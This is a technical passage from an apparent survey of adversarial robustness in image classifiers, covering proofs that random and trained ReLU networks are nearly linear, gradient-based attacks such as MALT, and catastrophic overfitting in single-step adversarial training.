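f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x)

where k is the number of hidden units (the width) and ψ is the activation function. Each output weight aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random, and each wⱼ consists of d random Gaussian weights with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

With ReLU units, the gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the units that are on, divided by √k. About half of the units are on and their directions are random, so the gradient's length is about √½ ≈ 0.71. When one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes by a vector of length 1/√k, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units.

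Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has length √3,072 = 55.4 and moves by a length of 1 in a random direction. Its direction turns by about 1/55.4 of a radian, which switches a fraction 1/(55.4π) of the units, or 57 out of 10,000. Each switch makes the gradient jump by 0.01, but the jumps have random signs and mostly cancel, so the gradient changes by about √57 × 0.01 = 0.076, or 11% of its length. With a million units, the same move switches 5,700 of them, but each jump is only 0.001 long and the total is again 0.076, so dividing the space into more pieces does not make the function rougher.

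This estimate holds for a direction that does not depend on the weights. An attacker moves along the gradient, which depends on the weights, so a proof has to cover every direction at once.

### Output, gradient and curvature at random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, gave such a proof for this network. They took images of length √d, so the input values have a mean square of 1 and each unit's input wⱼ·x is a standard Gaussian variable. (All lengths here are L2 lengths.)

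The expected square of the output is then the average of ψ² over a standard Gaussian variable, because the random signs aⱼ make the products of different units average to zero. For ReLU this average is ½, so the output is typically about 0.7 in size. The same calculation with the derivative of ψ gives the length of the gradient, and neither quantity depends on d.

For smooth activation functions, Bubeck and colleagues also estimated the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along a path. In the direction of a vector u of length 1, the curvature is

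(1/√k) · Σ aⱼ (wⱼ·u)² ψ″(wⱼ·x)

Each (wⱼ·u)² is about 1/d. The random signs reduce the sum of k such terms to about √k/d, and dividing by √k leaves 1/d. This is the curvature in a typical direction. In the worst direction it is about √d times larger, or 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. (If the layer has fewer units than the image has values, a larger term of about 1/√k dominates their bound.)

These three estimates imply that one step succeeds. An attacker who moves a distance r along the gradient, in the direction that brings the output towards zero, changes the output by about r times the gradient's length. The error of this linear estimate is at most r²/2 times the curvature. If the output and the gradient's length are both 1 and the curvature is 1/√d, then at d = 3,072 a step of length 1, which is 1.8% of the image's length, brings the output from 1 to 0 with an error of at most 0.009.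 A slightly longer step changes the output's sign.

The usual budgets allow steps longer than 1. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, a step of length 1 is an L2 perturbation of 0.2. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 then allows a length of 2.5, and a sign step of 8/255 has a length of 8.7. With the same round numbers, the curvature error is at most about 2% of the gain for the L2 budget and 10% for the L-infinity budget. The estimate from switching in ReLU units is less favourable, with a random move of length 8.7 changing the gradient by about 31% of its length.

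A short step is enough because the gradient is almost perpendicular to the image. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is exactly the dot product of the gradient and the image. With an output of about 1, a gradient of length 1 and an image of length 55.4, the angle between the gradient and the image is about 89 degrees. The attacker steps along the gradient, so a step of length 1 affects the output as much as the whole image does. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, identify this as the key fact behind the theorems on random networks, and it is the L2 counterpart of the √d law.

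In the theorem, the image is fixed and the weights are random. With probability at least 1 − γ, one gradient step of length at most a constant times √log(1/γ) changes the sign of the output. For smooth activations, the width can range from a constant that depends on γ to nearly exponential in d. For ReLU, it must be between about d log² d and about exp(d^0.24).

Bubeck and colleagues also tested random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, and with d and k above 50, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every sample. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which for d = 50 is longer than the image, so these sign changes alone are weak evidence that small perturbations are enough. At every depth, the average size of the smallest successful step stayed about the same as d grew, which is stronger evidence.

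### Three scales of distance

Bubeck and colleagues describe the function around an image at different scales. At the macroscopic scale, where a perturbation is comparable in length to the image, the function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, where the perturbation is much shorter than √d, the gradient changes by a negligible fraction of its length and the function is essentially linear. The attacker's step has a constant length, so it stays within the mesoscopic scale when d is large.

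For ReLU networks, the proof must also consider a microscopic scale, meaning distances much smaller than 1. To prove that the gradient is stable at every point the attacker might reach, Bubeck and colleagues check the points of a very fine grid and then handle the points in between. With a smooth activation, the gradient at any of these points is close to the gradient at the nearest grid point. With ReLU, two points can be arbitrarily close and still lie on opposite sides of a boundary where the gradient jumps.

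For ReLU they therefore count the units that can switch within a gap. A unit can switch within a distance s of a grid point with probability about 2s. They make the gaps about 1/k⁴, which is small enough that no more than 4d units can switch near any grid point, even though the number of grid points is exponential in d. Together, these units change the gradient by at most about √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors. This change is small only if the layer's width k is much larger than the input dimension d, which is why there is a lower limit on the width for ReLU.

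Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all units, whether on or off, also changes the sign of a ReLU network's output. This direction is the same for every image, so the attack doesn't need the gradient at the image. About half of the units are on, so the direction is about 45 degrees from the gradient and the step has to be about 1.4 times as long.

### Other widths, depths and activations

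Other theorems about networks with random weights make different assumptions about the network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limits on width, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covers convolutional networks. In each case, the perturbation is shorter than the image by a factor of about √d, apart from logarithmic or slowly growing factors.

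| Theorem | Network | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, constant depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also more than d log² d | Smooth or ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, constant depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
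| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, one or more hidden layers | Any width that grows with d | Almost any | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, constant depth | Limited growth from layer to layer | Smooth, not ReLU | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham showed that the gradient's length stays above a fixed value everywhere within a distance of about √log d of the image. Each layer is much narrower than the one before, so the matrices whose product is the gradient keep enough independent columns when some units switch off. This prevents the product from shrinking to nearly zero. An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps therefore lowers the output by at least √log d, which is more than the output's initial size. The gradient may change direction along the way, so this argument does not cover a single long step.

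For deeper networks, Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per layer. They allow jumps as long as these add up to much less than the gradient's length, and show that the jumps shrink as the layers get wider. The narrowest layer up to each point matters most, because the set of images within the attacker's reach has the fewest dimensions there, so the proof can use a smaller grid.

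Their result applies in the limit of very wide layers, so it is weak evidence about networks of practical size. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (C·h·log d_max)^(240h) units, where h is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with C = 1 and widths in the thousands, this minimum has more than 500 digits for a network with two hidden layers. The experiments with up to six hidden layers are better evidence about practical networks.

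However, Bartlett and colleagues prove that a very deep random network, whose depth grows as a power of d, can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. This is not a useful defence, because a constant function cannot distinguish between classes.

Montanari and Wu needed near-linearity only along the gradient, not in every direction. The gradient at an image x depends on which units are on, and whether unit j is on depends on its weight vector wⱼ only through the number wⱼ·x. The rest of the weight vector is still random given that number, so they could calculate the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step without a grid. Their result covers infinitely wide networks, so the earlier upper limits on width came from the method of proof and do not mean that extremely wide networks are safer.

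However, the scale of the inputs can matter. Montanari and Wu give the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If the image's L2 norm is much smaller than √d, every unit's input is close to zero, so a small perturbation leaves the output at zero. This cannot happen with ReLU units without biases, because rescaling the image only rescales the output.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because the same few random weights recur at every position. Daniely and Mehalel split each convolution into separate blocks, one for each spatial frequency, and showed that no block stretches its input by more than a constant factor. For large images, the gradient is therefore nearly constant along the step, and the step succeeds with probability at least 95%. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025)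 needs no limit on the width, but the perturbation it proves to exist is longer, and the proof doesn't show how to find it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that their own result extends to ReLU.

### Networks that stay close to their initial weights

A property of a network with random weights may disappear as training changes those weights. The easiest case to analyse is lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network hardly change because a tiny change to each is enough to fit the training data.

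*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and k hidden units as lazy if no hidden unit's weight vector moves further than C₀/√k from its initial value. The initial vectors have length √d and the images have length 1. With 784 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, a weight vector of length 28 can move at most 0.1.

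Wang and colleagues proved that, for a given image, one gradient step of length about 1/√d very probably changes the label for every lazy network at once. A lazy network's weights have moved so little that at most about √k of its k units have switched. By the argument used for random networks, this changes the gradient by about k^(−1/4) of its size, or 10% for 10,000 units. The result also covers any network that becomes lazy when all its hidden weights are multiplied by the same positive number, since the rescaling does not change its predictions.

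Therefore, no training method can produce a robust network within the lazy range. At a budget of 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, the error under attack is at least 90% for any distribution of images of length 1. This conflicts with an earlier analysis of adversarial training by Gao and colleagues, which assumed that a robust network exists close to the initial weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be wrong, though the two setups differ in some details.

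The theorem requires a width of at least about d^2.4 units and at most about exp(d^0.24). With the unspecified constants set to 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, so the evidence for ordinary image sizes has to come from experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, using adversarial training with PGD and moving the weights back into the lazy range after every step. With 1,000 units, accuracy under attack fell sharply to zero once the budget passed about 5/√d, which is 18% of the image's L2 norm at 784 pixels. They then fixed the budget at 0.2 and found that the networks became completely robust to PGD when the weights could move slightly more than 25/√k from their initial values. On this easy task, the networks were vulnerable because their weights were kept close to those initial values.

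*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) also attributes part of the problem to initialisation. When the random initial weights are large, a lazily trained network retains an additional vulnerability from before training.

### Where longer training leads

When the weights move far from their initial values, theorists can instead study the solutions that training approaches. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had done this for two-class ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, its weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. They approach a solution of a particular problem: keep the weights as small as possible while every training example has a margin of at least 1. (The solution satisfies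 the first-order conditions for an optimum, but it need not be the best one.)

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve these margins put the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, so this tendency should help robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that the same tendency can reduce robustness in a two-layer ReLU network.

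A dataset of d training examples illustrates the reason. Each example has a single non-zero value, √d, in a different position. Half are labeled 1 and half −1. One robust network for this data has a hidden unit for each example, with weights of 2/d times that example and a bias of −1. Each unit receives an input of 1 for its own example and −1 for all the others, so only its own example turns it on. At d = 3,072, no perturbation shorter than √d/2, or about 28, can change a label.

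Halving the weights and removing the biases leaves the output for every training example unchanged, and the smaller weights make the network better by the criterion that training follows. But every unit now receives exactly zero for all examples except its own, so a tiny change to the input can switch it on. An attacker can add 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples to a positive one. This switches on d/2 units, each of which lowers the output by 4/d, so the output falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation's length is only 2.8 for any d.

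The theorem covers n training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If both labels are common, a single perturbation of length about √(d/n) changes the predicted label of every example when it is added to examples of one class and subtracted from examples of the other. This holds for every two-layer network that training might approach, whatever its width. The theorem requires n to be at most about d/3 if the examples are exactly perpendicular, and at most about √d, up to logarithmic factors, if they are drawn at random.

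In experiments, Vardi and colleagues exceeded this limit, using up to d^1.5 random points with random labels. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the predicted labels of all examples on or close to the margin, which made up at least 92% of each training set. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far longer than people train networks in practice.

These results prove that short perturbations exist, but not that the network is nearly linear or that one gradient step would find such a perturbation. In the proof, the perturbation first raises the inputs of the units that lower the output until all of them are on. The output is guaranteed to fall only after that. Units that are off at the original example contribute nothing to the gradient there, so the gradient may not point along the perturbation.

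### New data in clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the fragility extends from training examples to new ones when the data form q clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. Networks that satisfy the same first-order conditions classify new examples correctly with high probability, yet a perturbation of length about √(d/q) changes almost all of these classifications. The training set can be much larger than d, as long as it includes examples from every cluster.

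A linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, explains the size of this perturbation. It separates the classes, but its output changes when the input moves towards any of the q centres, so its gradient is about √q times as long as that of a network with one active unit per example. Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are sensitive in the same direction. A robust two-layer network also exists, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 to fool it.

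A classifier for these data doesn't have to be fragile either. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate, but fooling it takes a perturbation whose length is comparable to √d.

The gap between the two is small at ordinary image sizes. With 3,072 inputs, exactly perpendicular centres and tight clusters of radius about 1, the theorem's conditions allow at most nine clusters, so the factor √q is at most 3, before constants. If the clusters are as wide as the distance of their centres from the origin, the conditions allow no clusters at this input size. The theorem shows one way training can produce fragile networks, but it does not explain the very short perturbations that fool networks trained on photographs.

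### Directions in which the data do not vary

Training may also leave part of the random initial network unchanged. For example, when a fully connected network is trained on images with duplicated pixels, the differences between the copies' weights stay at their random initial values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers the general case of data that lie in a subspace, meaning they vary in only some directions of the input space.

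Without weight decay, every update to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so training doesn't change the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace those images span. If an attacker perturbs an image perpendicular to that subspace, the first layer's pre-activations therefore change by the same amount as they would have with the original random weights.

Suppose the images occupy 100 of 3,072 dimensions. At initialisation, the part of the gradient perpendicular to those 100 dimensions has √(2,972/3,072) ≈ 98% of the full gradient's length. If training leaves the output weights roughly unchanged and about half of the units on, the attacker keeps almost all of this gradient. The attacker needs a longer step only if training has made the outputs larger. Smaller initial weights shrink the perpendicular part from the start, and weight decay shrinks it during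 training.

Real photographs do not lie exactly in such a subspace, and even slight variation in a direction allows training to change the weights along it. The amount of protection this gives depends on the size of the variation and the length of training.

### Deep trained networks and transformers

The theorems described here on trained networks cover only two-layer networks, and those outside the lazy range also assume specially arranged data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether deep networks that start from random weights remain nearly linear after training. A proof would have to track data-dependent changes in many layers at once. Training also correlates the weights, so the jumps may no longer cancel.

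A transformer's output can curve even where no unit switches, because its attention layers calculate from the input how strongly each part of it should influence the others, then multiply these strengths by other features of the same input. The theorems for fully connected and convolutional networks assume fixed weights between layers, so their curvature estimates do not carry over to attention.

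## Measured linearity, and when a single gradient step misleads

Theorems about near-linearity cover networks with random weights, or small networks trained under idealised conditions. For deep trained networks, researchers have to measure how well the gradient predicts the loss. The results depend heavily on the training method, and a form of adversarial training that uses little compute can make the gradient a poor predictor within a few hundred weight updates.

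### Two measures of linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the linearity error as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its linear prediction:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

The maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget, with the label fixed. The true rise in the loss is the gain g·δ plus an error of at most γ, so no perturbation can raise the loss by more than the largest gain plus γ. A small gradient therefore protects a network only if γ is also small.

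Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) used it to study when single-step training works.

Both measures are easy to calculate for the two-value loss 2a + b − 3ab from the discussion of many-step attacks. Its linear part is 2a + b, so the error at any point is 3|ab|, which reaches 3 at the corners of the square. The gradient is (2, 1) at the centre and (0.5, 2.5) at the point (−0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between them is 0.61. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and its cosine with the gradient at the centre is only 0.32.

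The measures can disagree. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so the alignment is always 1, but the logistic loss is still curved. In an earlier example, the loss rose by 0.27 where the gradient predicted 0.22. Alignment measured at random points can also miss curvature in the direction an attacker takes.

The linearity error is a maximum over every direction, but finding that maximum is as hard as finding the best attack. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 gradient steps. Their estimate can't exceed the true maximum, but it could be far below it for a network whose gradients are a poor guide for the search.

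### Logits along the path of an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues published an early plot of this behaviour in 2014. They moved an MNIST image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the sign direction and plotted all ten logits of an ordinarily trained maxout network. The curves were visibly made up of straight pieces. The wrong labels also stayed stable over a wide range of ε, and the group concluded from this that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space rather than small isolated pockets.

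A maxout network's logits are piecewise linear along any straight line, because each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The plot is informative because it shows that the pieces were long, but it covers only one image and one small network.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, made a broader measurement on two robust networks from RobustBench. One was a WideResNet, a convolutional network, for CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). The other was Swin-L, a vision transformer, for ImageNet. They chose a direction within the usual L-infinity budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and divided the move into 100 equal parts. At each point they calculated how much the gradient had changed relative to its original length:

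α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

Here N is the network's output and v is the move so far. If α is below 1, the gradient has turned by an angle of at most arcsin α, so when α is 0.5, the cosine of that angle is at least about 0.87.

Along random directions, α stayed very small and hardly varied between images. Along the gradient, each hundredth of the move changed the gradient very little, but the changes accumulated, so α was larger by the end and varied much more between images. Measurements along random directions therefore overstate how linear a network is along an attacker's path.

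The average α was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values. Melamed and colleagues read this as support for near-linearity at the mesoscopic scale, which requires that α not grow with input size. But the two networks also have different designs and face different budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of input size. A full step of 4/255 on ImageNet has an L2 length of 6.1, compared with 1.7 for 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

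Melamed and colleagues also tracked the logits from an image to its adversarial example and compared them with the straight lines predicted by the gradient at the original image. The logits curved but stayed close to the lines. They looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack failed, and the researchers suspect that such images cause most of the variation in α.

Swin-L is useful evidence because the theorems about fixed layers do not cover attention. Within 4/255, its gradient remained about as stable as the convolutional network's. But both networks are robust models, and adversarial training can make a network more linear, so these measurements may overstate how linear an ordinary transformer is.

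Melamed and colleagues also proved near-linearity for two-layer networks trained on images that lie in a subspace, for moves perpendicular to that subspace. The activation has to be smooth with a slope that never falls to zero, which excludes ReLU. With 10,000 hidden units, a smoothness constant of 1, images in a 100-dimensional subspace and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem limits the change in the perpendicular gradient over a step of length 1 to about 0.19 at ImageNet size and about 1.3 at CIFAR-10 size. If the activation's slope is at most 1, the CIFAR-10 limit is more than the length that the theorem guarantees for the gradient itself, so the proof gives no information about such a step on images that small.

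### Choosing a target class from the gradients

If the logits are nearly linear, their gradients at the original image should predict which wrong class an attacker can reach with the smallest change. AutoAttack's targeted attacks instead choose the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, without using these gradients, so on ImageNet they leave 990 wrong classes untargeted.

MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, takes the 100 highest classes and ranks them by

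(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_y‖

where z_y is the logit of the predicted class and z_i is the logit of the candidate. The attacker then runs Auto-PGD against the nine classes with the smallest ratios.

The ratio is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to a boundary, so a class with a lower logit can rank higher if its gap closes faster. DeepFool recalculates the ratio at every step, but MALT calculates it once and relies on the ranking staying valid along the path. Melamed and colleagues derive the rule for L2 distance but test it under L-infinity budgets, where the exact linear rule would divide by the L1 norm.

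They compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine robust networks. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on a few more, which lowered the measured robust accuracy of eight networks by at most 0.07 percentage points. For Swin-L, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 59.90% to 59.84%, or three images out of 5,000. In one example, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 left Swin-L's robust accuracy at 59.84%.

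MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and between 3.4 and 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100 because it uses fewer forward and backward passes. A complete AutoAttack run takes 9,727 passes, of which Square Attack uses 5,000 and FAB 2,727, while MALT takes 1,900. MALT saves passes by leaving out the other attacks, which it can do because its linear ranking chooses targets well enough that Auto-PGD doesn't need them.

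The first-ranked class also accounted for more of the successful attacks under MALT's ordering than under AutoAttack's. This is fairly good evidence that the gradients at the start of an attack carry information about where the attack ends, but not that a single step is enough, since Auto-PGD still recalculates the gradient 100 times for each target.

### Training on single steps

An attacker can correct for a misleading gradient by taking more steps. When a defender trains on single-step perturbations, the error goes uncorrected, and training can change the network until the single step no longer works as an attack.

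Goodfellow and colleagues cut their maxout network's error under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on sign perturbations, which they recalculated as the weights changed. Error on unperturbed digits also fell, from 0.94% for the original network to an average of 0.78% for a larger one.

Perturbations made with the original network produced an error of 19.6% on the adversarially trained network, slightly higher than the 17.9% from perturbations made with the trained network's own gradient. An attacker with the true gradient should normally do better than one using another network's gradient. The difference is small, but it suggests that the trained network's gradient may have become less reliable for finding damaging perturbations. A many-step attack would have been a better test, but the paper did not report one.

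Qin and colleagues later measured how the number of attack steps in training affects linearity. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD. To measure robust accuracy, they targeted each wrong class in turn, using differences between logits.

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Linearity error, order of magnitude |
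|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 0.1 |

A linearity error of 10 is very large for cross-entropy, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.00005. In this experiment, the change came between two and four steps, and further steps added almost nothing.

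Training can lower the loss at the end of a single step in two ways. It can flatten the loss throughout the budget, which makes the network robust, or it can bend the loss so that it rises near the image and falls again before the corner where the step ends. The function 2a + b − 3ab has the bent shape. The sign step ends at (1, 1), where the loss is no higher than at the start, while at (1, −1) it is higher by 4. Training on the point (1, 1) would not penalize the higher loss at (1, −1).

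Adversarial training is also not equivalent to a gradient penalty here, because a network that makes the loss curve can keep a large gradient without incurring the penalty.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training needs only one extra gradient per update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that it could work if each attack began at a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes, and an ImageNet network to 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours. An earlier fast method had needed 10 and 50 hours, respectively, to reach the same accuracy.

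They also identified a failure, called catastrophic overfitting, that may explain why earlier attempts had not worked. During training, accuracy under many-step attacks can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or rises. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the network has overfitted to one kind of attack and may still classify unperturbed test images well.

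A random start does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it both with random starts and in "free" adversarial training, which uses the same backward pass to update the weights and the perturbation. Stopping training before the collapse avoids the worst outcome but gives a weaker network than training could otherwise produce.

The failure is clear at larger budgets. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random starts and a budget of 16/255, and the network collapsed in the 13th epoch. The final network classified 80.80% of unperturbed images correctly and 76.62% after a single-step attack, but 0.00% after ten steps of PGD. The best checkpoint from training reached 26.01% under ten-step PGD and 12.63% under AutoAttack.

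Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in more detail. In ordinary single-step training at 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the data and the next. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took about 75 batches.

The directions of the attacks diverged before the accuracies under them did. The cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD fell only after that. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 and accuracy under PGD from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%.

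Pan followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse and found that those with the smallest gap between the correct logit and the next-highest tended to fail first. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median. In a separately trained network, images failed in a similar but far from identical order (rank correlation 0.48).

After such a collapse, the network has learned something specific to the size of the training step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network trained at a fixed budget of 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. For steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The higher accuracy at 6/255 shows only that the longer step missed adversarial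 examples closer to the image.

### A learned trigger or a drift in the weights

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. An attacker uses the true label to calculate the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learned to use this information could classify the training perturbations correctly without becoming robust.

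In their 16/255 experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared the sign perturbations of different classes during training. The classes formed separate groups at the fifth pass through the data, before the collapse, but overlapped completely by the 20th. The researchers infer that the network had developed an additional pathway for perturbations, which by then dominated the gradient.

They then added a term to the training loss. As printed, it rewards perturbations that differ from the running average of their class, which should discourage a shared trigger. The network no longer collapsed and finished with 73.34% accuracy on unperturbed images, 33.99% under ten-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack.

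The intervention supports the trigger account, but the measurements after the collapse do not fully fit it. If each class has its own trigger, the perturbations of different classes should remain distinguishable, but the measurements show complete overlap. Zhao and colleagues describe the triggers as weak, so their measure of overlap may have failed to detect them.

Pan looked at the path of the weights instead. The training software keeps a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights do. Throughout the collapse, the network with averaged weights stayed 44% to 46% accurate under ten-step PGD. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recalculating the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

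Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly changes the training loss. Gradient descent therefore does almost nothing to bring them back. If the drift has no consistent direction, averaging cancels part of it, which would explain why the average stays robust for longer.

The two accounts seem to disagree about the training loss. If the network had learned to detect a trigger, its loss on training perturbations should fall. Consistent with this, accuracy under the single-step attack rose in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, from 34.31% in the best saved version to 76.62% at the end. Pan also found higher single-step accuracy at the collapsed weights, but no improvement in the loss.

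Part of the explanation may be Pan's use of label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the true class. With a smoothing value of 0.4 and ten classes, the usual formula gives a minimum loss of about 1.44, while random guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change in the loss therefore covers between an eighth and a fifth of the range between these values, so the loss may be more sensitive to the collapse than the percentage suggests.

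Pan tested the drift account by resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images fell more than eight points below its best value. Pan added this reset to a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits of original and perturbed images, which had collapsed in half of its runs. With the reset, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 50.45%.

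The result depends on when the reset happens. With a threshold of ten points, one run reset an epoch later, from an average that had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan also calculates that after four runs without a collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

The remedy does not work for ordinary single-step training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Pan attributes this to a consistent bias in the drift. The detailed measurements of the collapse also come from ordinary single-step training, so they do not confirm the assumption that the drift is unbiased. The flat path better explains why training fails to reverse a collapse than why the collapse begins. The trigger account offers a reason why it begins, and both accounts could be true of the same network.

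### Penalties that keep the loss linear

If a bent loss causes the failure, a defender can penalise the bending. Qin and colleagues train on

L(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ*|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strengths of the two penalties. Each update starts with a short gradient search for δ*. The λ term then penalises the linearity error, and the μ term the predicted change in the loss. Together they limit how far the loss can change within the budget.

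Perhaps surprisingly, penalising γ alone also limits the gradient. Cross-entropy is curved, so a large change in the logits usually bends the loss, and a loss that stays nearly straight can't be very steep. Qin and colleagues derive the approximate bound

|g·δ| ≤ √(2γ / p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the true class. For p_y = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the predicted change is at most 0.47, and for γ = 0.01 it is at most 0.15. The bound ignores the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. In practice, including the μ term still improved results on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

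The penalty allowed training with few search steps. With two steps and the γ penalty alone, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255, compared with zero for two-step adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty reached 52.81%, compared with 49.79% for an adversarially trained network of the same size.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the regulariser gave 47.0% robust accuracy with two steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. These results were strong in 2019, but Swin-L reached 59.90% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget in later tests by Melamed and colleagues. Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, and they did not attack all 1,000 classes in turn because that would have taken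 too much computation.

The advantage disappeared at 16/255. The regularised network had 6.1% robust accuracy, compared with 6.3% for the adversarially trained one, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was lower (51.2% against 64.1%). Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, because the perturbed images appeared to contain parts of objects from other classes.

GradAlign, a regulariser by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, encourages a high cosine similarity between the input gradients at the image and at a random point within the budget. In their experiments, it prevented catastrophic overfitting and narrowed the gap to many-step training. It slows training because the penalty contains input gradients, and updating the weights requires differentiating those gradients again, which is known as double backpropagation.

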